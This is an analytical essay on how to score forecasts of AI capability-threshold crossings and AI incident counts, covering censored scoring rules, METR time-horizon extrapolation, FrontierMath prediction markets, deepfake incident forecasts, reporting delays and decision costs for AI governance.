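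Their method fixes a scoring date and replaces every later date, forecast or actual, with that date. Suppose the scoring date is month 12 and no model has crossed the threshold by then. With the costs above, a 10% quantile of month 6 scores 6, because the safeguards have been idle for six months so far. A quantile of month 11 scores 1, and a quantile of month 20 counts as month 12 and scores 0. If a model had crossed in month 10, the month 20 forecast would have scored 18, because it would have counted as two months late instead of ten.

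The score is incomplete, but it doesn't reward misreporting a quantile, because cutting off the dates before finding the quantile gives the same result as cutting them off afterward. This isn't true of a mean. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance to month 6 and a 40% chance to month 30, for a mean of 15.6 months. Another gives a 60% chance to month 6 and a 40% chance to month 40, for a mean of 19.6. Up to month 24, the two forecasts predict the same observations, so no score that uses only those observations can make 15.6 the best report for the first forecaster and 19.6 the best for the second. Taggart and colleagues prove the general version of this result. Any chance that no model ever crosses the threshold also makes the mean date infinite, while a 10% quantile usually remains finite.

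Full distributions can also get a fair score. One option is to add up the Brier scores for every deadline until the scoring date τ:

∫₀^τ (1{T ≤ t} − F(t))² dt,

where T is the crossing date, F(t) is the forecast probability of a crossing by t, and 1{T ≤ t} is 1 if the crossing has come by t and 0 otherwise. Another is a version of the log score. If a model crosses before τ, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the crossing date. If none has, it is −ln(1 − F(τ)). A forecaster who gave 35% to a crossing by the end of 2028 would score 0.43 if none had come by then.

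Scoring only the thresholds that models have already crossed, because their dates are known, favors forecasts of early crossings. Suppose each threshold has a 20% chance of being crossed in month 6 and is otherwise crossed in month 30. At month 12, every crossing in the sample will have come in month 6, so a forecaster who predicted month 6 with certainty will appear to be perfectly accurate. The sample excludes the thresholds that will be crossed in month 30, which would show that the forecaster was overconfident.

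Taggart and colleagues measured this bias with 10,000 simulated product failures. One forecaster made the best use of the most information. Another had the same information but systematically predicted failures too early. Lower scores are better:

| Scoring method | Correct forecaster | Forecaster who is too early |
|---|---|---|
| Only failures in the first 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| An improper adjustment for censoring, at 2 months | 0.007 | 0.005 |
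| Fair method, at 6 months | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| Fair method, at 12 months | 0.479 | 0.558 |

The method in the second row, from earlier research on survival times, includes the cases that haven't failed yet, but it too favours early dates. When a product fails early, the method adds an extra penalty for probability placed beyond the scoring date, but when a product survives, the penalty for having predicted an early failure counts only the time up to that date.

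The fair method also works on real forecasts. In a comparison of two flood-forecasting systems, there was no minor flood within seven days for more than 81% of the 665 times forecasts were issued, yet the scores showed a statistically significant difference, although a record of AI thresholds would have far fewer cases.

The scoring date can change how forecasters rank. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who predicted failures too late scored better than an unbiased but less informed one when scoring stopped at six months, but worse when it stopped at twelve. The score covers only users whose deadlines fall before the scoring date, so the scorer should choose a date that suits the decisions being covered, and should choose it before seeing the results. Tests of AI often break the second requirement, because their makers stop using them once models do too well. When the record ends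 then depends on how fast AI has progressed, a kind of censoring that the method of Taggart and colleagues doesn't cover.

Evidence on how well AI models forecast dates is harder to interpret when the questions cover only events that have already happened. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models when particular scientific advances would become public. All six tended to answer too late, with median errors from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. But the scored questions covered only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would appear to answer too late, because the sample leaves out the advances that took longer. Guessing the sample's average date for every advance beat every model, scoring 0.857 against 0.270 for GPT-5.4 (higher is better).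 Much of that advantage comes from information about when the sample ends.

Wu and colleagues also asked about events that had not yet happened, which avoids this bias. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, they asked when a model would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May, earlier than any of the forecasting models had predicted, but this is only one event.

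### Extrapolating time horizons

To forecast a crossing, people commonly extend a trend in measured ability until it reaches the threshold. The best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR gives AI systems 228 software tasks and records how long each task takes a human professional. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d months, it will reach a threshold H after

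d × log₂(H/H₀) months.

*METR Time Horizons* compares METR's original estimate, a doubling every seven months, with a more recent one of every three and a half. The starting point is also uncertain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55. Suppose the threshold is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The forecast time to the crossing is then:

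| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 30 months | 15 months |
| 16 hours | 24 months | 12 months |
| 55 hours | 11 months | 6 months |

Extending one trend line from 16 hours gives only a central date, so a developer that needs a 10% quantile has to weight all these cases, including the possibility that the trend changes again.

The starting horizon is hard to measure because only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could do almost all of them. Longer tasks are hard to build. METR staff, replying to a critic in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, mentioned a new set of tasks that AI systems seem to have partly mastered while it was still in development. The method of analysis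 also matters more near saturation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is equivalent to about two months of progress at the slower pace, or one month at the faster.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR's standard method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve instead, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's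 on all 12 measures they tried.

The re-analysis changes little for today's forecasts, because most of the changes affect systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and the estimates for the strongest systems hardly move. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The re-analysis matters more for thresholds longer than any task in the set. Tasks that take weeks could include a flat stretch like the one below 30 minutes, which AI systems would pass through much faster than the trend predicts, or a steep stretch, which would delay them. METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so it can't show which is happening.

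### Extrapolating a combined scale

Another approach combines many benchmarks, so that the trend can continue after any one of them saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

To forecast when models will reach a score s, one calculates the capability they need, C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α, and extends the trend in C to that value. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, they would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028, which Ho and colleagues translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

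Ho and colleagues also checked what the method would have predicted in September 2024. It would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pace had roughly doubled in 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The fit probably also overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that hardly any model can solve yet, as they acknowledge, and so puts the crossing too late. Developers are likely to care most about thresholds on such benchmarks.

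Forecasters can also use combined scores to predict a time horizon before METR measures it. On 7 April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone* (Donahue, 2026) used them to predict a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos. METR later estimated at least 16 hours, consistent with the prediction, although almost any prediction between 8.5 and 55 hours would have been within its interval.

Some forecasters extrapolate the effect of AI on AI research instead. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives one forecaster's median estimates that AI assistance makes coding twice as fast and that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months. If that trend continued, coding would become ten times as fast in about 16 months. It would take 39 months if the current speedup were 1.04, which the forecaster regards as roughly the lower bound, and 8 months if it were 4, the average in an internal Anthropic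 survey. Forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore differ by years on the crossing date because they disagree about the current speedup.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. By 21 December, the best score was 18.8%, according to Manifold, a play-money prediction market. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. A straight line through the first two scores would have reached a little over 40% by September. An S-shaped curve, as in the combined scale, would have reached about 75%, which is closer but still too low.

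Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had asked traders to forecast the best result by the end of 2026. Before the September result, they gave a 30% probability to the most likely range, 60–70%, and 4% to a score of 90% or more. An earlier set of Manifold prices also had the top range at 4%. If the outcome is in that range, the market's log score would be 3.2, worse than the 2.1 for spreading probability equally over the eight ranges. A developer with a cost ratio of 5% and a threshold of 90% would have waited at a price of 4% and been unprepared for the result. Events with a 4% probability sometimes happen, so one such result doesn't prove that the traders were badly calibrated.

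Another small market shows the value of the 10% quantile. Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* covered FrontierMath as a whole. Its nine traders gave 6% to a date before 2026, 21% to 2026, 17% to 2027 and 14% to 2028. If probability is spread evenly within each year, the median was in mid-2028 and the 10% quantile around March 2026. If we take the crossing date to be September 2026, when the threshold for the hardest tier was crossed, planning on the median would have made the developer about 21 months late, at a cost of 189. Planning on the 10% quantile would have made it six months early, at a cost of 6.

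Forecasters did better in 2025 than in 2026. The last estimate for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 42.4%, close to the 40.7% that Manifold listed for the easier tiers on 21 December. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks in 2025. But in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that her January 2026 forecasts for software felt "much too conservative" a month later.

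### Disputes over whether a model has crossed

The Tier 4 forecasts are harder to judge than the scores suggest, because the test changed while the questions were open. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the revision of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If the official answers to all 19 faulty problems had been wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the original version. Traders who doubted that any model could reach 90% may have been right about that version.

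Metaculus and Manifold dealt with this change differently. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which had 143 forecasters, but resolved the parts about other benchmarks. Manifold's rules count the revised version if its difficulty is comparable. The same forecast could therefore receive a very bad score on one site and no score on the other. Annulment is understandable when the test has changed this much, but it also removes a case of unusually fast progress from the record, which may make forecasters who expected less progress look more accurate than they were.

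Thresholds without a numerical test are even more open to dispute. Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She later decided that it clearly could, but then found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed, as she explains in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence).

For dangerous capabilities, what often matters is how much a model helps someone do harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring this by dividing people's performance on a task with the model by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. Leading AI companies have all promised to track something similar, but they use different tasks and criteria, so one company could report that a threshold has been crossed when another would not. Researchers also have to use safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks,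 and performance on the substitutes may not predict performance on the real ones.

Studies that test whether a model has crossed a threshold can take months, so the recorded date may be well after the actual crossing. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real crossing is worse than a false alarm, and they want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. Larger studies would miss fewer crossings but may take longer. Some models are never measured. METR, for example, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

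A disagreement of a few months about when the threshold was crossed can reverse a ranking. Suppose one test puts the crossing in month 10 and another puts it in month 13. Under the first test, planning on X costs 4 and planning on Y costs 9, but under the second the costs are 7 and 2, so Y ranks ahead of X. A forecasting question should therefore specify the test and its version, who decides the outcome, and what happens if the test changes. If the date is still disputed, the scorer can at least report the costs under each date.

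### Many thresholds, one trend

Tracking more thresholds seems an obvious way to get more evidence about forecasters. But if general progress in AI drives all the crossings, each new threshold adds little. Suppose every pair of forecast errors has correlation ρ. The average of n errors is then only as informative as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 thresholds and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.9. No number of thresholds could raise it above 2.

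The combined scale suggests that the correlation is high. It gives each model a single capability number, which accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Suppose two forecasters agree about the difficulty of ten benchmarks, but one expects capability to rise by 0.35 units a year and the other by 0.55. If the actual pace is 0.69, the second forecaster will be closer on all ten crossing dates, but only because of one more accurate judgement about the pace, which could have been luck.

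Agreement among forecasters can be misleading for a similar reason. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They add that good calibration on short, precise questions may not transfer to vaguer ones about the distant future. In a spring 2026 survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier. They may all have been responding sensibly to the same news, but that would mean their forecasts are not independent.

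Statisticians can allow for dependence by grouping related results. Taggart and colleagues averaged the scores from eight places on the same river system before testing whether one forecasting system was better. Nguyen and Fithian calculated their uncertainty from 79 families of related tasks instead of treating all 228 tasks as separate evidence. An evaluator of AI forecasts could similarly treat mathematics thresholds crossed in one burst of progress as a single group.

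Forecasts in different domains are somewhat more independent tests of skill than forecasts in the same domain. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but not on software engineering. Predicting both results would have shown more skill than correctly dating ten mathematics thresholds.

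## Forecasts of incident counts

Forecasters of incident counts can check their forecasts every month, so they should build track records much faster than people who forecast capability thresholds. But the outcome is harder to determine, because the number of incidents on record for a given month can keep growing for most of a year and depends on what journalists cover and what companies must disclose.

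### Three forecasts of deepfake incidents

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from disease surveillance to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn mostly from news reports. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. A tool based on a language model sorted the incidents by type. Deepfakes (AI-made fake images, video or audio) accounted for 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. These incidents averaged 0.2 a month until mid-2020 and 13.2 a month over the last eight months of that period.

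The researchers used three statistical models to forecast the next 12 months:

| Model | Incidents per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |

ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own recent values and errors, projects a stable level well above that of earlier years. Prophet, a forecasting program, extends the upward trend. The Gaussian process projects a decline because it fits a smooth curve that tends to return to its average over long horizons. Abraham and colleagues offer the average of the three forecasts, 9.3, as a central planning figure, but they advise planning for several scenarios because the models disagree so much.

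### How many cases to staff for

Suppose an agency investigates deepfake incidents and must fix its capacity before the month begins. Each incident it can't handle costs 9, and each idle slot costs 1. If 12 incidents then occur, the forecasts compare as follows:

| Model | Absolute error | Cost of staffing for the central projection | 90% quantile | Cost of staffing for the 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
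| ARIMA | 3.2 | 28.8 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| Prophet | 4.4 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 7.3 |
| Gaussian process | 9.4 | 84.6 | 4.6 | 66.9 |

ARIMA has the smallest absolute error, but staffing for its central projection would leave an agency 3.2 slots short, at a cost of 28.8. Staffing for Prophet's would leave 4.4 slots idle, at a cost of 4.4.

That comparison is unfair to ARIMA because it sets staffing at the central projection. With costs of 9 and 1, the best level is the 90% quantile, for the same reason that unequal costs led to a 10% quantile for readiness dates. Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2025), in *A Set of New Tools to Measure the Effective Value*, use the same rule to value forecasts of quantities such as energy volumes. They assume that the forecaster knows both rates in advance, and note that the forecaster would otherwise have to predict them too.

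The quantiles in the table are rough. In a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the center, and the 90% quantile lies 1.28 standard deviations above it. ARIMA's 95% interval is 7 wide and centered on 8.8, so its standard deviation is about 1.8 and its 90% quantile is 8.8 + 2.3 = 11.1.

Staffing for the quantiles shrinks the gap between ARIMA and Prophet from 24.4 to 0.9, so most of ARIMA's deficit came from using the wrong summary of its forecast. The remaining gap is too small to matter. ARIMA's quantile gives a lower loss than Prophet's for any outcome below 11.9, so ARIMA would have scored better if there had been 11 incidents instead of 12. The Gaussian process does badly with either summary because 12 incidents is far outside its interval.

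### More variation than a Poisson model allows

If incidents happened independently and at a constant average rate, the monthly count would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Real counts usually vary more, which statisticians call overdispersion. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake counts had 1.85 times the variance of a Poisson model after allowing for trends, media attention and the availability of deepfake tools. Their methods section gives higher ratios, 12 to 14, for both deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, while a more detailed analysis of autonomous vehicles gives 1.2. The higher ratios may come from counting by report date, since one incident can produce a burst of reports.

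Deepfake incidents are not independent, because scammers copy each other's methods and a famous case makes journalists look for more. The underlying rate therefore changes from month to month. If the rate is λ, the variance of the count N is

Var(N) = E(λ) + Var(λ).

Suppose the Poisson rate is 5 incidents per month in half of all months and 15 in the other half. The mean count is 10, but the variance is 10 + 25 = 35. The 10 is the Poisson variance, and the 25 is the extra variance from the changing rate.

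A common remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which has a variance of μ + αμ² for a mean of μ. Abraham and colleagues used it to measure changes in deepfake risk, with α set at 1.5. A value of 0.5 fitted the counts better but left too little variation for a later step in their analysis. At a mean of 8.8, the standard deviation is 6.9 with α at 0.5 and 11.2 with α at 1.5, so an agency shouldn't base its staffing on a value that researchers chose for another purpose.

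None of the three forecasts uses this distribution, and two have intervals too narrow even for a Poisson model. ARIMA's interval implies a standard deviation of 1.8, compared with 3.0 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The interval may include uncertainty about the average rate but not the variation of individual months, which the agency also has to staff for.

If each model's central projection is instead treated as the mean of a Poisson distribution, the 90% quantiles become 13 for ARIMA, 22 for Prophet and 5 for the Gaussian process. With 12 incidents, the costs are 1, 10 and 63, so ARIMA ranks first again. However, these costs apply to corrected forecasts, and the correction shouldn't count in ARIMA's favor.

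ARIMA also has trouble with small counts. For autonomous vehicles, its 95% interval ran from −0.9 to 2.5 incidents a month. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) forecast how often people would mention or exploit particular software flaws. Their ARIMA-family models also sometimes predicted negative numbers, with intervals that could span many orders of magnitude. Poisson regression gave steadier forecasts, but in one test it missed the end of a burst and predicted too many sightings.

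### Counts that keep growing

A count taken soon after the end of a month is usually too low. Epidemiologists correct for this by nowcasting, which means dividing the number of cases reported so far by the share expected to be reported by then. If six incidents have been reported after a month, and 60% usually are by then, the estimate is 6/0.6 = 10. Abraham and colleagues found that the median delay between incident and report was one day for deepfake incidents since 2021, and that 97.7% of incidents appeared within four months. They therefore corrected only the last four months, multiplying the count by at most five.

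Those delays are probably underestimates. A database downloaded in October can't include an August incident that the press first reports in December, so long delays are missing from the recent data. An editor may also add a case months after the press reported it.

The growth of the count for October 2025, the first month of the forecasts, fits this suspicion. Atherton's (2025) *AI Incident Roundup*, which lists new entries in the database, includes nine entries from that month whose titles describe an AI-made image, video or voice of a real person. Atherton's February 2026 edition added four more, the May edition two and the August edition two. Only 13 of the 17 cases, or 76%, were on record three months after the month ended.

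The delay would have changed which forecast looked better. These are the costs of staffing for each model's original 90% quantile, using the October count at each date:

| Date of the count | October incidents | ARIMA's cost | Prophet's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 9 | 2.1 | 10.3 |
| February 2026 | 13 | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| May 2026 | 15 | 35.2 | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | 17 | 53.2 | 2.3 |

In November, ARIMA's central projection of 8.8 looked almost exactly right, and its staffing cost was the lowest. By February, Prophet had the lowest absolute error and staffing cost. A forecasting contest should therefore state in advance when it will take the final count, and should wait at least nine months to take it if a prize depends on the result.

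The same rough count gives 11 incidents for November 2025, 20 for December and 17 for January 2026. The average over the four months is 16.3, almost exactly Prophet's projection. Staffing for the 90% quantiles would have cost an average of 4.7 a month with Prophet, 46.7 with ARIMA and 105 with the Gaussian process. Absolute error ranks the three models in the same order. The count so far is seven for February and nine for March, but both counts are likely to rise.

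These counts come from reading titles, so they may not match the classifier behind the forecasts. They broadly agree with a tally by Cybernews, a technology news site, which found 179 deepfake incidents in the database for 2025, or about 15 a month, according to TechRound. Prophet's lead is also based on only four months, and a single wave of scams or press interest could have raised the count in all of them.

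### What the number measures

Booth (2026), in TIME, reported that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. But part of any rise comes from how people collect the cases. About 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed fake videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Searches of Balkan media earlier in the year had added scams from 2023 and 2024. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

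Another database can have a very different total. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes the OECD's mostly automated tracker, which added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025. The OECD also notes that incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A forecaster could be right about one database and wrong about the other, so a question about "the number of AI incidents" needs to name its source.

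Press coverage can also lead to more press coverage. In a February 2026 post, Atherton described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that the Guardian reported the post as a study four days later. Their regression associated a rise of one standard deviation in web searches for "deepfake" with 88% more incidents. The estimate wasn't statistically significant, but an effect of that size would be more than enough to reverse the ranking of ARIMA and Prophet.

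Incident counts can also rise because people use AI more. If people make twice as many deepfakes and the same share cause harm, the number of incidents doubles. Abraham and colleagues tried to adjust for this by counting users' stars for eight deepfake programs on GitHub, giving older stars less weight. By that measure, risk in the last eight months of their data was close to its historical average, even though the number of incidents was the highest ever. Stars are a weak measure of use, however, because many people make deepfakes with commercial apps that aren't on GitHub.

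Autonomous vehicles allow a better check of press-based incident counts, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, and shifting one of them by up to six months never raised it above 0.20. The press-based count was almost no guide to the number of collisions, although some mismatch was likely because the database includes other places and other kinds of incident.

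The two records moved in opposite directions when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, but heavy press coverage raised the average number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the database over the following six months. A forecaster who had correctly predicted fewer collisions would have scored badly on the press-based count.

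The fall at Cruise came from taking cars off the road, so it doesn't mean that the cars had become safer. Mileage data help separate changes in safety from changes in the amount of driving. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database gained 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat and the rate per mile fell, though by little enough that it could be chance. An agency that has to investigate each incident needs a forecast of the number, while a regulator deciding whether to allow more vehicles on the road needs a forecast of the rate. The best forecaster may differ between the two.

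### Trivial and grave incidents

A plain count gives every incident the same weight. The database has one entry for a fake photo of Donald Trump using a walker and one for deepfake advertisements through which 5,000 Swedish investors lost 500 million kronor (roughly $50 million). The staffing example makes the same simplification by assigning a cost of 9 to every incident the agency misses.

One way to correct a plain count is to weight incidents by severity. Abraham and colleagues tried this for autonomous vehicles, with weights of 1 for negligible harm, 3 for minor, 10 for substantial and 50 for severe. The plain count showed no clear trend. The weighted total rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe.

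No incident was rated severe, not even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the Uber crash that killed a pedestrian in 2018, because the ratings measured effects on national security. Counting both crashes as severe would raise the total weight of the 75 incidents from 180 to about 275, and the two crashes would make up more than a third of it.

Better ratings are hard to obtain. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten types of harm in each of ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed more closely with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion than the experts had with each other, so automatic rating may be workable. But a model that matches the experts will also repeat any mistakes they share. With these weights, moving one incident from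 substantial to severe adds as much to a month's total as 13 minor incidents.

The problem is worse if severity is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total harm. In one standard model, the probability that an incident's harm exceeds x is x^(−a) for x ≥ 1. The variance is infinite if a is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if a is 1 or less. The average harm in a short record is then a poor guide to future harm, because a later incident may be much worse than any so far. A forecaster who ignored the possibility of a disaster could have the best score for years.

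An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking for the probability of at least one incident above a stated level of harm, such as ten deaths or $100 million in losses. The outcome is then yes or no, so the evaluator can score the forecasts at the cost ratio of someone who could prepare for such an incident. The evaluator has to choose the threshold before the results are known, and severe incidents will still be rare, so a fair comparison may take many years. This method also leaves open how much worse a disaster is than a minor incident, and people may disagree about that.

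### New reporting duties

A change in the law can raise the incident count even if harm stays the same. According to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of advanced AI models to report safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027.

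Suppose developers have 20 such incidents a year, five of which normally become public. If a reporting duty makes 16 of them public, the count more than triples. A forecaster who predicted five, correctly expecting no change in safety, would have an absolute error of 11. Another who predicted 15, wrongly expecting AI to become three times as dangerous, would have an error of only one.

A shorter reporting deadline can also make the correction for delay inaccurate. Suppose half of a month's incidents used to be on record when the month ended, so analysts doubled the count. If a new law raises that share to 90%, nine incidents out of ten will be on record, and doubling will give 18. The error disappears once analysts estimate the delay from new data, but by then an agency may have hired investigators for an increase that never happened.

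These laws will probably have little direct effect on the deepfake series, since they place duties on model developers and most of those cases involve scammers and other users. They could have a large effect on counts of serious incidents at AI companies, but only if the reports become public, and some schemes keep them confidential. Anti-Corruption Report mentions one run by MITRE, an American non-profit, which encourages companies to share incidents privately.

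Forecasters can account for a new law by predicting both the number of incidents and the share that will be recorded. In the example above, they would predict 20 incidents a year and a rise in the recorded share from 25% to 80%. Evaluators would still need a way to check the share, such as an audit of company records. They could also count incidents under both the old and new rules for a year to see how much of the increase came from the law.

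Whether to remove a law's effect on the count before scoring depends on the decision the forecast informs. An agency that must investigate every report needs more staff when reports triple, even if AI is no more dangerous, so the forecaster who predicted 15 was more useful to it. The forecaster who predicted five would have been more useful to a regulator using the same count to decide whether AI models need tighter limits.

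## When the costs of a governance decision cannot be stated

The argument for ranking forecasters by decision costs is that the best choice of action depends on how likely an event is, and bad forecasts lead to higher-cost choices than good ones. The better forecaster is therefore the one whose forecasts would have led to lower costs. This argument assumes that there is an identifiable decision, that the scorer knows its costs, that the decider acts on the forecast, and that the action doesn't change whether the forecast event happens.

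A fruit grower facing frost meets all four conditions. The grower must either cover the trees or leave them uncovered, knows the price of the covers and the crop, follows the forecast, and can't change the weather. A company or government making a decision about AI may meet none of these conditions.

### A loss between $1 billion and $10 trillion

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent an AI-assisted catastrophe. The probability at which it becomes worthwhile depends on how bad the catastrophe would be:

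| Loss averted | Cost ratio | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| $500 billion | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 trillion | 0.0005% | 1 in 200,000 |

Nobody knows whether the likely toll of an attack with an engineered virus is closer to 100 deaths or a million. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the total is $1 billion for 100 deaths and $10 trillion for a million, and both losses are hard to rule out.

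Suppose one forecaster gives the catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If the loss is $1 billion, neither forecast justifies the safeguard, and if it is $10 trillion, both do. The forecasts lead to different actions only if the loss is between $5 billion and $500 billion, so people who disagree about the loss may also disagree about whether the difference between the forecasts matters.

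Evaluators can't use track records to test forecasts near the bottom of the table. After 59 forecasts with no event, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the events happen less than 5% of the time, if the cases are independent. To be equally confident that they happen less than 0.0005% of the time, the evaluator needs roughly 600,000 forecasts with no event, which would take 6,000 years at 100 forecasts a year. Comparing forecasters doesn't help much either. If one always says 0.001% and another always says 0.0001%, their total log scores after 1,000 forecasts with no event are 0.010 and 0.001. That difference is almost no evidence about which side of the threshold the true probability is on.

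Some people would treat the loss as infinite, for example if the catastrophe could cause human extinction. The cost ratio is then zero, so every forecast above zero leads to the same action and gets the same score. An infinite loss also can't guide a decision, because it would justify any safeguard at any finite price. If delaying a careful developer could itself slightly raise the chance of extinction, it would justify both the delay and avoiding the delay.

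The largest loss in the table may also be too small, because the table includes only outcomes that someone has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that many catastrophic AI risks are unanticipated as well as unobserved. Analysts make this problem worse by inferring future risks only from past experience. *Dark Speculation* proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophe scenarios before trying to put numbers on them.

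### Asking insurers for a number

Insurers estimate the cost of rare disasters as part of their business, but according to EconoFact, they often doubt that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data on AI incidents. EconoFact also cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much coverage as it might need for litigation.

Terrorism posed a similar problem after the attacks of September 2001. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) recommends copying part of the American response. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and disable a large cloud provider with malware. At least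 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

This exercise would supply the number missing from the cost ratio, because it estimates the loss if the event happened, whatever its probability. Losses in one modeled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. If an AI catastrophe were that expensive, the $50 million safeguard would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.02%.

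An AI catastrophe could be global, with one failure setting off others, while the terrorism scenarios are local and specific. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but reply that many AI catastrophes would do familiar kinds of damage, like that of a cyberattack or an epidemic, and that people also thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001. The exercise takes few enough resources to be worth trying. But an estimate for one scenario doesn't indicate which scenario to use, and insurers would probably leave out harm that nobody insures against, such as harm to later generations.

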